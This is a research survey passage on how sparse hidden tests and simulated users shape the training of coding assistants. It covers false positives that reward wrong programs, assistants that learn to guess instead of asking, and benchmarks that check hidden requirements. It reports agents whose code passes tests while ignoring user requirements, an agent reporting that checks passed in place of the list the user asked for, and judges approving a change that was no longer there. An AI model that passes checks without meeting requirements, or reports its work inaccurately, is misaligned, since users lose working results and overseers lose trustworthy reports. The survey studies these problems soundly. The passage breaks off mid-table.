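The false positives were concentrated in relatively few tasks. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This audit took little compute and flagged 77 of the 250 tasks. During training, 46% of the rewarded programs on those tasks failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the rest.

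On some flagged tasks, every passing program in the audit had failed the extra tests. In training, only 15% of the groups with mixed rewards on those tasks contained even one correct program. In the other 85%, a stricter suite would mostly have replaced a misleading reward with no reward at all. This may partly explain why better tests helped so little.

Liu, Wang and colleagues found a larger effect on software repair. Their model, Qwen3.5-4B, receives a description of a bug, called an issue, and can run commands and edit files for up to 100 turns. The interaction still involves no user. They began with 17,861 tasks whose tests failed on the faulty software and passed after the official fix, which is the usual check for such data. A second language model then tried to write plausible but wrong repairs from the issue alone. On 5,351 tasks (30%), such a repair earned the full reward.

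For most of these tasks, the researchers strengthened the tests until the wrong repairs failed and the official fix still passed. They then trained two versions of the model on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the original tests and one with the stronger tests. Before training, the model solved 47.4% of 483 held-out tasks. The version trained on the stronger tests solved 59.1% after 200 steps, while the version trained on the original tests never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps.

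This result probably isn't due to the stronger tests accepting more correct code. Adding checks makes a suite harder to pass, so the stronger tests should have rejected at least as many correct repairs as the originals. The main weakness is that most of the paper's comparisons rest on a single run.

Several differences could explain why the effect was larger than in Zhang's study. Liu, Wang and colleagues used only tasks whose tests were known to accept a plausible wrong repair, whereas most of Zhang's tasks had no measurable problem. Their model also had much more room to improve through training.

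Another possible reason is the rule for retiring tasks. When all eight attempts at a task pass, the model never trains on that task again. By step 250, the run with weak tests had retired 40.9% of its tasks, compared with 29.0% for the run with strong tests. The model trained with strong tests was better but appeared to have mastered fewer tasks, so many of the other model's successes must have been false. Weak tests therefore rewarded wrong repairs and also removed tasks the model could still have learned from.

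### From corner cases to hidden requirements

A contestant can work out most corner cases from the problem statement. If the statement allows 100,000 squares, the program has to be fast, and a stronger suite rewards the model for noticing this. An assistant can't work out the shop manager's refund policy that way. These experiments show that models can learn to make better use of information they already have. They don't show whether stronger suites would lead a model to ask for information it lacks, because the model can't ask questions in training or on the benchmarks.

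Some of the effects should still appear in conversations, since they depend on the reward and not on where the information comes from. For example, a rule like that of Liu, Wang and colleagues would remove the shop's task from the training set as soon as all eight programs in a group passed, even if they all counted refunds.

Stronger tests may be less effective at first in conversations. On the tasks that Zhang's audit did not flag, nearly every group with mixed rewards contained a correct program for the model to learn from. An assistant that seldom asks questions will rarely satisfy an unusual requirement, which puts it closer to the 15% case. Zhang's results are also weak evidence about a shared habit such as guessing, because the mistakes varied widely. On the task that produced the most persistent false positives, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different.

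The usual standard for a fair test also has to change. Liu, Wang and colleagues found 1,233 tasks whose tests required behaviour that the issue didn't mention, and rewrote those issues to state it. When they strengthened tests, they allowed only checks that followed from the issue or from the software's established behaviour. Both choices make sense for a model that can't ask anyone. In collaborative training, however, rewriting the issues would give away what the assistant is supposed to ask about, and limiting the checks in this way would rule out the refund test. A designer would need to let tests also check anything the simulated user would have explained if asked.

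## Studies that train assistants with simulated users

When a model can ask questions during training, its reward depends on both the information it gathers and its ability to solve the problem. Several groups have trained assistants this way since early 2025, and the trained assistants generally ask better questions and finish more tasks. In the coding studies, though, most of the evidence for these improvements comes from the same kind of automatic scores used as the reward, and none of the studies appears to report how many accepted programs were wrong.

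### How ColBench builds and scores a task

The coding tasks that Zhou and colleagues built for ColBench work like the shop example, with ten hidden tests and a single reward of 1 or 0. Each function has up to 50 lines. The assistant has up to ten rounds of messages with the simulated user, which answers briefly and never writes code. The assistant is instructed, in capital letters, to try to ask clarifying questions, so even untrained models ask some.

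Llama-3.1-70B wrote each task, including its tests, after reading an excerpt from a web page. The automatic filter doesn't remove suites that check very little. Zhou and colleagues inspected the 1,000 test tasks by hand but don't describe what they looked for, and they don't report inspecting the 10,000 training tasks. Even a careful reader can miss a gap in the tests, because it is easier to confirm that a test is right than to notice that no test covers a case such as a refunded order.

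| Assistant | Tasks solved | Tests passed | Tests passed by failed programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no conversation | 6.9% | 11.8% | 5% |
| GPT-4o, no conversation | 16.2% | 27.6% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 22.4% | 34.2% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rejection fine-tuning | 28.2% | 40.9% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multi-turn DPO | 34.4% | 48.0% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SWEET-RL | 40.4% | 56.8% | 28% |
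| GPT-4o, untrained | 40.4% | 54.6% | 24% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, since a solved task passes all ten tests. Without conversation, Llama's failed programs passed only 5% of their tests. Misjudging the input format would cause such broad failure, because the program would crash on nearly every input, whereas forgetting a refund filter would not. Much of the useful information in ColBench's conversations may therefore be about the input format.

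As training improved the assistant, its failed programs passed more of their tests, so the remaining errors affected fewer inputs. A suite of ten tests is most likely to miss such errors, so the share of false positives may grow with training. Similarly, HumanEval's tests caught a smaller share of GPT-4's mistakes than of CodeGen's.

### Passing without asking

A program can pass even when the model asks no questions. The model may guess a withheld detail correctly, work it out from the names of the function and its arguments, or guess wrongly about a detail that no test checks. GPT-4o's 16.2% includes all three cases, but only the wrong guesses are false positives.

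Sampling several programs for each task would help separate details the model can infer from lucky guesses. A detail it can infer should come out the same way nearly every time, while lucky guesses should be mixed with failures. If two programs both pass but give different outputs on some new, valid input, the tests have a gap, and at least one of the programs is usually wrong. For the shop's function, one order list with a refund would be enough to show the difference.

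Zhou and colleagues report scores for coding without conversation only for untrained models. If SWEET-RL also raised the score without conversation, part of the rise from 22.4% to 40.4% would come from better guesses about what the tests expect rather than from better questions.

### Where a false positive goes

Rejection fine-tuning is the simplest of the three training methods. Zhou and colleagues collected 15,000 conversations between the original Llama-3.1-8B and the simulated user, kept the ones whose programs passed, and trained the model to reproduce them. If the training tasks are about as hard as the test tasks, roughly 3,400 conversations passed. If 14% of those programs were wrong, which was GPT-4's rate on HumanEval, the model was trained on about 470 conversations with incorrect programs. Where the assistant in those conversations failed to ask a question it should have asked,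 the model would learn that too.

Models trained with this method closely follow their examples. The larger Llama-3.1-70B solved 35.0% of the tasks before training and only 31.9% after training to imitate the smaller model's successes.

Multi-turn DPO learns from pairs in which a conversation that produces incorrect code but passes the hidden tests is preferred to any conversation that fails them. This is true even if the assistant in the failing conversation asked about refunds, filtered them correctly and then made an unrelated mistake with empty lists.

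SWEET-RL uses the same kind of pairs to train a *critic*, a second model that scores each of the assistant's turns. The critic reads the reference solution, which the assistant can't see. For a turn of L tokens, its score is

score = (1/L) · Σ log(critic's probability of the token / frozen model's probability of the token)

where the frozen model is a copy of the critic from before training. Training raises the total score of the conversation that passed relative to the one that failed. In a second stage, the assistant writes 16 candidate replies at each turn and the critic ranks them. DPO then makes replies from the top half more likely relative to replies from the bottom half. No tests run in this stage, so a false positive reaches the assistant only through what the critic has learned from it.

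### Can the critic make up for missing tests?

All of the critic's preferences come from pairs that the tests labelled. The reference solution includes the refund filter, so the critic has the information it needs to value a question about refunds, but the frozen model receives the same solution. Before training, the two models are identical, so every reply scores exactly 0, however well it matches the reference. If no test covers refunds, raising the subject doesn't make a conversation more likely to pass, and the critic can't learn to favour the question from the shop's task.

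The critic might still learn to do so from other tasks. Where the tests do check a filter, conversations that uncover it lead to code that passes more often, and the critic may learn the general rule that a question is good if its answer reveals a condition in the reference solution. It would then favour the refund question in the shop's task. As with the assistant's own learning, learning from other tasks could make up for scattered gaps in the tests, but not for a detail that the tests almost never check, such as output order.

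The published results fit both possibilities. When Zhou and colleagues trained the critic without the reference solution, the assistant's success rate dropped from 40.4% to 31.2%, which is below the rate with multi-turn DPO. The reference solution evidently helps the critic recognise turns that lead to passing code. The tests can't show whether it also helps with details they don't check.

In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the critic preferred a reply that would establish whether the returned list could contain duplicates. A model trained to predict success directly gave a confusingly worded alternative a 97% chance of leading to a correct program. Tests could easily miss a detail as narrow as the handling of duplicates, but Zhou and colleagues don't say whether a test covered it. Comparing the critic's scores for questions about tested and untested details would be informative and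 require no new training.

### A trained assistant's conversation

The SWEET-RL paper includes a full conversation about a function that decides whether a government should recognise a tribe. The reference solution returns True if the tribe already has recognition, or if some record shows an ancestry ratio of at least 0.25 and three required documents. The trained assistant brought up the ratio several times, but the simulated user kept replying that it wasn't sure of the figure, so persistence doesn't guarantee an answer. The simulated user did give the figure to two untrained assistants working on the same task.

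The trained assistant's final program leaves out the ratio. It also looks for the wrong field names, so it returns False for any records in the reference solution's format. It would fail any test that expects True, but it would pass a suite in which every expected answer is False. Zhou and colleagues don't say whether it passed. They present the conversation as an example of an assistant that collects all the information before answering, but the assistant answered without collecting the information about the ratio.

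### Credit for answers that change the next message

Kong and colleagues later trained assistants on ColBench with the same ten tests per task, but added a reward that doesn't depend on the tests. After each reply from the user, their method, InfoPO, computes the probability of the assistant's next message twice, once with the real reply and once with the reply replaced by "No information found". The assistant's question gets more credit when the average difference in log-probability per token is larger. Suppose the manager says that refunded orders don't count, and the assistant's next message is the program. The manager's answer makes the refund filter much more probable, so the question earns credit even if no test checks the filter.

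This credit has the most weight when every conversation in a group gets the same test result, because the tests then give GRPO no training signal. A group of eight passing programs could therefore still teach the assistant to ask questions. But InfoPO measures only how an answer changes the assistant's next message. If the assistant asks about refunds and then about empty lists before it writes the program, the answer about refunds barely changes the second question and gets little credit. Averaging over tokens also dilutes the effect of a one-line change to a long program.

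Kong and colleagues prove that success requires a minimum amount of information. If the user has one of M equally likely intentions, and the reward is 1 only when the assistant identifies the right one, an assistant that always succeeds must gain at least log M nats from the user's answers. For example, two independent yes-or-no details give four possible intentions, so the minimum is log 4, or about 1.39 nats. If sparse tests check only one of the details, the assistant needs to identify only that one, and the minimum falls by half to log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

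Across the paper's benchmarks, InfoPO beat GRPO-based methods by 14% to 16%. ColBench performance is again measured by the ten tests, so the results would not show any improvement on untested requirements.

### CollabLLM and the cost of length

A long conversation costs nothing in ColBench's reward, but it does in CollabLLM's. Wu and colleagues built their coding task from 600 problems in an existing collection, BigCodeBench. GPT-4o-mini plays a user who knows the full problem and reveals it gradually. The reward for a conversation is

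pass rate of the final code − min(0.0005 × tokens, 1) + engagement score

where a judge model gives the engagement score on a scale from 0 to 1. A question and answer that total 100 tokens cost 0.05, the same as the penalty in the earlier refund calculation. At 2,000 tokens the penalty reaches its maximum and cancels the entire reward for passing every test.

CollabLLM scores each reply by running three simulations of up to two further turns and averaging the rewards. A question, which doesn't solve the task by itself, therefore gets credit for the code that follows from the answer.

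The conversation also continues after the assistant shows its code, so the simulated user can object to a wrong guess. In one example, the user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained Llama-3.1-8B also converted the text to lowercase and removed common words such as "the". The user objected, but the final program was still wrong. The trained assistant asked about the user's preferences first, and its program passed every test.

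If the simulated user objects to a wrong guess, the conversation gets longer, so the length penalty can lower the reward even when the tests miss the mistake. This could favour asking over guessing, but only if the simulated user notices the mistake. A less knowledgeable user might not, according to the instructions that Wu and colleagues published for their document-writing task.

The table shows the coding results for the untrained model and for two of the four trained versions, which used different training algorithms.

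| Assistant | Pass rate | Tokens per conversation | Engagement score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.3% | 1,590 | 22.0 |
| Untrained, with instructions to ask | 11.0% | 1,510 | 33.7 |
| Trained with PPO | 14.0% | 1,350 | 40.7 |
| Trained with online DPO | 13.0% | 1,310 | 52.0 |

Engagement rose much more than the pass rate, and the most engaging assistant didn't write the best code. Many of the added questions may have concerned details that the tests don't check. But the same pattern would appear if the judge overrated questions, or if the model was too small to make good use of the answers. Wu and colleagues compared versions of the reward only on document editing, so the coding results don't show how much the engagement score contributed.

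After training on code, the assistant also asked for clarification more often on questions about short stories. It did so on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. In a study with 201 people, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%, but the participants were writing documents, not code.

### Rewarding questions the user can answer

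*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) rewards questions according to how much effort they demand of the user. A language model cut detailed software bug reports from an average of 194 words to 11, and only the simulated user received the full report. A question is low-effort if the full report contains the answer, so low-effort questions are the ones that uncover hidden requirements. A question is medium-effort if the user has to think about it and then can't answer, and high-effort if the user would have to investigate, such as by reading the code.

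The PPP method adds 0.05 to the reward if all the questions in a conversation are low-effort. It subtracts 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one. Another term rewards the assistant for following the user's preferences, such as being asked only one question at a time.

The rest of the reward comes from the task. To save computing, Sun and colleagues trained the assistant only to name the functions that need changing. They scored it with F1, which is high when the assistant names most of the right functions and few wrong ones. This scoring needs no tests and counts every function in the official fix.

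The proactivity score in the next table is the percentage of sessions that required no more than low effort from the user. A session also fails if the assistant gives a wrong answer to a vague report without asking a question.

| Reward used in training | Task score (F1) | Proactivity score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 38.6 | 43.7 |
| All three terms | 56.3 | 75.6 |
| No reward for proactive asking | 53.4 | 37.8 |
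| Task score only | 56.8 | 42.5 |

Sun and colleagues suggest that without a reward for good questions, assistants ask many poor ones and do worse at the task. But the run trained only on the task score also lacked that reward, and it got the highest task score, which doesn't fit their explanation. Rewarding good questions more clearly reduced the user's effort.

Their preliminary runs provide a rare measurement of how penalties affect good questions. With neither the bonus nor the penalties, the assistant asked 4.65 questions per session, of which 2.39 were good. With the penalties alone, it asked 0.81, of which 0.72 were good. The penalties were aimed only at bad questions, but they also removed about 70% of the good ones. Some of these may have been redundant, but the result supports the concern that an assistant can learn to avoid questions more broadly than the penalty requires. Adding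 the 0.05 bonus to the penalties raised the number of good questions to 1.02.

Before training, the assistant asked at least one question about half of the vague reports. After training with all three terms, it did so for all of them, and it still seldom asked about precise ones. Vague and precise reports are fairly easy to tell apart, though, when one has 11 words and the other 194. The shop manager's request is harder because it looks complete and lacks only one rule.

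Sun and colleagues then gave the assistant vague reports, asked it to repair the software, and graded the repairs with unit tests. Success on 100 tasks rose from 29% to about 36%, and questions per task rose from 0.1 to 1.8. The assistant can't have learned to exploit gaps in these tests, because they weren't used in its training. The result is therefore cleaner evidence than ColBench's that learning to ask questions improves code, although the gain is only about seven tasks. With the original precise reports, success fell from 55.8% to about 53%.

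### Checking every withheld detail

The closest thing to a reward that covers every requirement comes from image generation. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) split a detailed description of a photograph into separate facts, each with a yes-or-no check such as "Is the car red?" They hide between 1 and 15 of the facts and rewrite the rest as an ordinary request.

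The assistant, Qwen3-8B, asks as many questions as there are hidden facts, without knowing the number in advance. It then writes a full description for the image generator, and a judge model checks the description for each hidden fact. The reward is the share of hidden facts that the description contains. Apart from the judge's mistakes, c is 1 for every requirement.

Training raised the share of facts the assistant recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. In a comparison that ColBench lacks, the assistant had to write the description without asking anything. It recovered 14.8% before training and 13.6% afterwards, so the improvement came from its questions and not from better guesses.

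The reward gave no credit for the act of asking. A score given only at the end can evidently teach a model what to ask, if the score covers what the user left out. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether a model would choose to ask, because training fixed the number of questions. When Pranav M R and colleagues let the trained assistants decide when to stop, the assistants asked fewer questions, and recovery fell by 7 to 13 percentage points.

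They also tested the assistant with 76 people, who tried to recreate a picture by describing it and answering questions for as long as they liked. With the trained assistant, people answered an average of 2.81 questions per picture instead of 4.90 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. The questions and answers improved the match between the generated image and the target nearly twice as much with the trained assistant (0.0160 against 0.0085 in cosine similarity). The trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer, so people read and wrote more in total. The similarity measure differs from the checks that gave the reward, so it is less likely that the assistant had merely learned to score well on those checks.

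### From simulated users to real people

Gains with a simulated user don't always carry over to real users. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant that differed only in the simulated user they practised with. One copy practised with a language model instructed to play a person, which is the usual method. Another practised with a model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

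The first copy earned higher rewards as training went on, but in a study with 283 people it won only 51% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, about the same as chance. The second copy won 58%. Making the role-playing model larger didn't improve the assistant on an automatic benchmark of real requests, but making the fine-tuned model larger did.

On the same benchmark, the two copies did not differ significantly in coding and debugging. Suh and colleagues suggest that success on such tasks depends mainly on the assistant's ability to solve the problem. That may not hold when the request leaves out a requirement, since the assistant then needs the user to supply it. Model judges provided the rewards, so the study tests the simulated users but not the effect of hidden tests.

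In a study with 33 real programmers, participants gave Sun and colleagues' assistant an overall rating of 3.75, against 3.45 for the untrained version. The assistant asked questions in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the baselines. But the share of problems solved was almost the same, at 71% and 70%. This may be partly because the assistant had trained only on finding the functions to change and not on repairing them.

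### Training and evaluating with the same kind of test

ColBench's training and test tasks come from the same process, so if Llama-3.1-70B tends to leave some kind of requirement out of its tests, it probably does so in both sets. An assistant could then learn to guess such requirements without lowering its score on the test tasks. Nobody appears to have re-graded ColBench programs with stronger tests.

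A rough calculation shows that SWEET-RL's lead over multi-turn DPO is more sensitive to wrongly accepted programs than its lead over the untrained assistant. If 14% of the accepted programs were wrong for both the untrained assistant and the one trained with multi-turn DPO, their true success rates would be about 19% and 30%. SWEET-RL's assistant would then be no better than the DPO assistant if 27% of its own accepted programs were wrong, and no better than the untrained one if 52% were.

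Training with SWEET-RL therefore probably improved the programs, but its lead over DPO is less certain. If the error rate were the same for all the assistants, their ranking would not change, but the HumanEval audit found that one model's rate can be about twice another's.

Re-grading the programs would not show how training changed what the assistants ask about. An assistant that handles refunds correctly may have asked about them or guessed the right convention. To find out, someone would have to read the conversations from before and after training and record which hidden requirements the assistant asked about, including those that no test checks.

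## Evaluations that check each hidden requirement

Unlike ColBench, several 2026 evaluations separately record what the user held back, what the agent found out and what its program did.

### Finding out and following through

*ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from 480 open-source projects in 12 programming languages. Models wrote a full specification of each project, about 6,800 tokens on average, and then reduced it to a vague request of about 280 tokens. The agent gets the vague request and has to build the program from scratch.

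The missing details, slightly more than 20 per task on average, go into a set of records, each with a prepared answer and a list of phrases that should trigger it. The agent may ask 16 questions. A language model playing the user matches each question to the records and passes on up to three answers, or gives a stock reply if nothing matches. This model never sees the original code or the hidden tests, so it can't leak them.

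Peng and colleagues separately report the share of hidden details that an agent's questions uncovered and the share of tests its program passed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 uncovered 73.7% of the details and Claude Opus 4.8 uncovered 69.6%, but GPT-5.5 passed slightly fewer tests (37.2% against 38.2%). Across the six models, those that uncovered more details usually passed more tests, though general ability could explain both. Between 20% and 29% of each model's questions matched no record.

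Changing the set-up for a single model is a more direct way to see whether information helps. These results are for GLM-5.1, an open model, on 50 of the smaller tasks:

| Set-up | Hidden details uncovered | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 questions allowed | 57.9% | 22.9% |
| 16 questions allowed (default) | 63.8% | 37.4% |
| 24 questions allowed | 71.4% | 34.4% |
| Default, with a different model playing the user | 75.2% | 27.4% |
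| Default, with different agent software | 72.0% | 28.4% |
| Default, plus example tests as files | 61.2% | 61.8% |

Going from 8 questions to 16 helped a lot, but going to 24 did not. By far the largest gain came from giving the agent some example tests as files it could run. The agent could already get the same examples by asking, so the files gave it a way to check its work but no new requirements.

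Agents also failed on requirements they were given without having to ask. When they received every prepared answer at the start, four of the six models did worse than with the full specification. The answers came in fragments that the agent had to organise and remember.

Good questions would hardly ever receive credit under an all-or-nothing reward on these tasks, because no model passed every test on more than 13 of the 480.

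ICAE-Bench doesn't link each hidden detail to the tests that check it, so it is harder to tell how often agents pass *without* learning a requirement. *SWE-Clar* (2026) is better suited to measuring this. It uses 512 questions with reference answers to check what the agent understood, and separate acceptance tests to check what the software does. If an agent answers a question wrongly but its software passes, either the agent was lucky or the tests have a gap. In *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), the model questions the user and writes a requirements document before any coding, so a missing refund rule would be visible in the document. But the paper uses existing benchmarks to evaluate the code, so its evaluation would inherit any gaps in their tests.

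### Requirements that never reach the agent

In ICAE-Bench the agent has to ask about hidden requirements, but in *PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) a simulated user reveals them at set points. The benchmark therefore mainly measures whether agents act on what they are told. It uses 231 tasks from five coding benchmarks and gives each one a user profile, such as a shop owner who can't install software. The profile adds requirements, for instance that the owner must be able to undo the change. To succeed, an agent has to pass the original tests and meet every added requirement. GPT-6 Astra had the best result on a subset of 100 tasks, succeeding on 48% of them.

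Wang, Hou and colleagues distinguish three properties of such an evaluation. *Specification coverage* means the written requirements include everything the task needs. *Delivery fidelity* means each requirement reaches the agent on time and unchanged. *Fulfilment* means the agent does what the user told it to do.

A good fulfilment score is not evidence that the written requirements are complete or that the simulated user revealed them. If the requirements omit the refund rule, an agent can break it by counting refunds and still fulfil every listed requirement. If the rule is listed but the simulated user never mentions it, the agent may fail through no fault of its own or satisfy the rule by luck.

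In one of their case studies, some requirements never reached the agent. GPT-6 Luna had to improve how a small programming language loads its modules, and the user was to reveal the details in stages. The user also asked the agent to leave a personal file alone. A model judging the conversation couldn't confirm from the evidence it had that the file was unchanged, so the conversation never moved on to the detailed rules for circular imports, debugging output and command-line options.

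A final judge decided that the agent had met both added requirements it had received, but its code passed only 7 of the 20 hidden tests for new behaviour. In another run, where the agent had the full task description from the start, its code passed 19. One pair of runs can't prove the cause, but a training reward based on those tests would have penalized the agent for missing details the user never gave.

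Wang, Hou and colleagues checked whether the simulated user delivered the task description in part of the benchmark. In 60 completed conversations, the user's second message contained the full original description word for word. They did not make a similar measurement of the meaning of freely worded messages.

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026) comes closer to one. It rebuilds 109 tasks from 11,260 recorded sessions in which real people worked with coding agents. A simulated user knows what the original person wanted and sends a message when the agent's work calls for one. Depending on the agent, the simulated user's messages conveyed 71% to 74% of the original requests, weighted by importance.

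The rest may be missing because the agent has already done the work, so the user has no reason to ask for it, or because the simulator left a request out. In the second case, the agent's score can suffer for something nobody asked for. This can happen even if the simulated users seem realistic. When four people tried to tell simulated users from real ones, they mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to chance.

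### What user corrections reveal

SWE-Together also counts how often the user has to correct the agent. An explicit correction counts as 1 and a hint that something may be wrong counts as 0.2. Claude Opus 4.8 needed 1.38 corrections per task and solved 63% of the tasks, while MiniMax-2.7 needed 2.17 and solved 40%. Across seven models, the correlation between corrections and success was −0.92.

The count shows work that a final score leaves out. Suppose one agent asks about refunds before it starts, and another wrongly includes them and fixes the code after its manager corrects it. Both programs pass, but the second agent's manager had to find the mistake.

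A low correction count is weaker evidence of understanding, because the simulated user has to notice a mistake before correcting it. An agent that includes refunds without saying so receives no correction if the user misses the error. The count is also the same whether the agent asked or guessed correctly.

### Passing the tests and ignoring the user

PersonaCodeBench's separate grades show how often code that passes the tests violates something the user asked for. Across many models and settings, 1,962 attempts have both grades:

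| | Met the added requirements | Did not meet them |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the original tests | 695 | 179 |
| Failed the original tests | 491 | 597 |

Of the 874 attempts that passed the tests, 179 (20%) did not meet the user's other requirements. The 20% includes mistakes by the judges. It also isn't an estimate of how often the code was buggy, because many of the requirements concern explanations, permissions or records of testing, which no test of the final program could check. One manager, for example, wanted a list of what a user would do and see in each scenario, but the agent reported only that its checks had passed.

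Learning about the requirements late doesn't seem to be the main difficulty. When GPT-6 Luna received them all in the first message, its success rate rose only from 19% to 20%. Removing the added requirements and their checks raised it to 45%. Part of that gap comes from how the tasks were selected, because Wang, Hou and colleagues looked for tasks where GPT-6 Luna passed the original version and failed the extended one.

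In *CodeChat-Eval*, Guo, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2026) study instructions that the tests can't check. A model solves a problem from HumanEval or MBPP and then receives nine follow-up instructions, such as removing comments or avoiding recursion. None of these should change the program's output, so EvalPlus's enlarged test suites still apply after every turn. But a program can ignore an instruction and still pass, so c is 0 for every instruction.

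A model judged whether each new version followed its instruction. It judged that 3,955 (19%) of the 20,623 versions that passed the tests did not, and that 13,497 (73%) of the 18,395 versions that failed did. Whether a version followed its instruction was almost unrelated to whether it passed the tests.

Every model's code also got worse over the conversation. Between the first and last turns, GPT-5's success rate fell by 20% on the HumanEval problems and 27% on the MBPP problems, while the rate for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, fell by 67% and 69%. GPT-5, from 2025, was the newest model in the study, so current models may do better.

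Following instructions to *add* something broke 16% to 18% of previously correct programs on average, though the figure was about 6% for the most reliable model. This supports the earlier point that acting on an answer can lower s, the chance that the rest of the program works.

### Hidden tests and hidden requirements

A test that checks an unstated requirement can also be unfair. In *RELIC*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in CooperBench, where two agents each add a feature to the same project and succeed only if both features pass their tests. They hold that "test instances may be hidden, but task requirements should not be".

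If a program must read any valid JSON file, an unfamiliar JSON file is a fair hidden test. But one CooperBench task asks for JSON and CSV, while its tests also require YAML. Another asks for error handling, but its tests accept only the exact message "Editing failed", which the task never mentions.

Du and colleagues found 38 such problems, which affect 183 of CooperBench's 652 pairs because the benchmark combines each feature with several others. The final policy excludes all 183 pairs. Du and colleagues classify 111 of them as definitely defective. In most of the rest, the task allows several interpretations but the tests accept only one.

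Three earlier systems, all using GPT-5.5, each still passed 23 or 24 of the 111 defective pairs, based on a comparison of the published totals with and without those pairs. They probably guessed what the tests checked or reproduced memorized code from the original project. Du and colleagues' own system, which used Claude Opus 4.6, passed only five.

The exclusions therefore helped their system, which scored 63.0% against the strongest competitor's 63.5% without them and 79.1% against 74.4% with them. The audit ran alongside the system's own evaluation, so the system's failures may have drawn more attention to some defects than to others. This casts more doubt on the ranking than on the defects, many of which are clear from the published descriptions.

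*BackendForge* (2026) applies a similar rule while building its tests. A reviewing agent rejected 113 candidates that required behaviour the visible specification didn't clearly support.

This rule would exclude the refund test if applied to the shop manager's opening request. The test is fair in a collaborative task, because the assistant can get the answer by asking one ordinary question, and the `status` field in each order gives it a reason to ask.

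Being able to ask doesn't make every hidden requirement fair:

- The simulated user may not give the answer, as happened with the ancestry ratio in the SWEET-RL conversation.
- The test may demand more than the answer contains. If the user says only that errors need a message, a test for "Editing failed" is still unfair.
- The limit on questions may be too low for the number of missing details.
- The requirements may conflict. In some CooperBench pairs, one feature's tests contradict the other's, and no answer could satisfy both.

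ICAE-Bench's simulated user is also stricter than most real users. Its instructions are to volunteer nothing and reject vague questions, so an agent can ask a sensible question and get only the stock reply.

### Mistakes by model judges

Tests can't grade an explanation, so these evaluations often use models to judge whether requirements are met. For PersonaCodeBench, two software engineers reviewed 148 of the model judge's decisions, which matched their own 71% of the time. The engineers agreed with 89% of its "satisfied" verdicts, but it gave that verdict to only 74.5% of the requirements they considered satisfied.

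Together with the published rate of agreement on accepting or rejecting, these figures imply that the judge accepted about 18% of unsatisfied requirements. Youden's index, the acceptance rate for satisfied requirements minus the rate for unsatisfied ones, is then about 0.57, compared with 0 for a suite with no relevant test. A model might still learn to exploit the judge's errors.

When a judge voted three times on the same evidence, its votes differed in 25% of decisions about one agent's work and 8% of decisions about another's. Judges also reach different conclusions from different evidence. In one attempt, a judge following the conversation marked three requirements as satisfied, but the final judge marked all three as unmet.

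Judges that mostly see the agent's messages can approve work that no longer exists. In one case, an agent made a change for a shop owner and supplied scripts to undo it. The agent tested the scripts, which removed the change, and didn't reapply it. The judges still responded positively, but an automatic check found that the change was missing.

Two of the CodeChat-Eval researchers checked 100 of the judge's decisions and found 75 correct. The judge reported violations in 23% of all follow-up turns. If a quarter of its decisions are wrong, the true rate could be from about 2% to 48%, so the 19% violation rate among passing programs is only a rough indication.

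A judge's criteria can be wrong too. SWE-Together's judge applies a fixed list of goals to the final code. On tasks where code from the original session was available, that code met the passing standard only 78% of the time. About 35% of the unmet goals concerned the process, such as finding the cause of a bug before editing, which a judge can't check from the finished code.

Even ICAE-Bench's measure of how many details an agent uncovers depends on the model that simulates the user, because that model matches the agent's questions to records. With the same agent and records, changing the simulated user's model raised the share of details uncovered from 63.8% to 75.2%, while fewer tests passed.

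### Finished models and their training

All of these evaluations measure models after training, and none compares models trained with different test suites, so they don't show why an agent fails to ask about refunds. It may have learned from sparse tests that asking isn't rewarded, it may never have learned to ask, or the software around it may discourage questions. That software can greatly affect results. On ICAE-Bench's smaller tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 53.3% of the tests with one agent program and 31.5% with another, although it uncovered slightly more details with the second.

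The results show that capable models still miss requirements and often mishandle the ones they learn about. To determine whether sparse tests cause this, researchers would need to train two copies of one model on the same conversations but with different test suites. Recording each question the copies ask, as ICAE-Bench does, could then show whether the copy trained on weaker tests asks less about the details those tests left out.

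## Trials of better tests and of rewards for asking

If assistants learn to guess from sparse tests, developers can add tests for the missing requirements or reward good questions directly. Researchers have tried each, mostly in separate training runs.

Added tests can reject correct code as well as incorrect code. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) added tests to the original CodeContests by altering existing inputs, and required 30 correct solutions to give the same output on each. These tests, together with some filtering of problems, cut the rate of false positives from 62% to 4%. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) later ran the collection's own correct solutions on its tests, and some of those solutions failed on 35 of 122 problems.

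### Choosing tests by the programs they reject

*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* presents RobustTests, a method that starts from the tests in CodeContests+. A language model reads a problem and its correct solution, then writes subtly wrong versions of the solution. The method keeps a wrong version only if it passes some of the existing tests and fails others. When several versions pass and fail the same tests, the method keeps only one.

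The model then writes inputs meant to make these faulty programs fail. A checking program removes inputs that break the problem's rules, and the correct solution supplies the expected outputs. The method discards tests that every faulty program passes. A clustering algorithm groups the remaining tests that reject similar sets of faulty programs, and the method picks from each group in turn until it has about 40 tests. Without the grouping, most of the 40 might catch the same mistake.

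The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, on about 3,300 problems with different versions of the tests:

| Tests used in training | Reward | LiveCodeBench score |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ | All-or-nothing | 65.4% |
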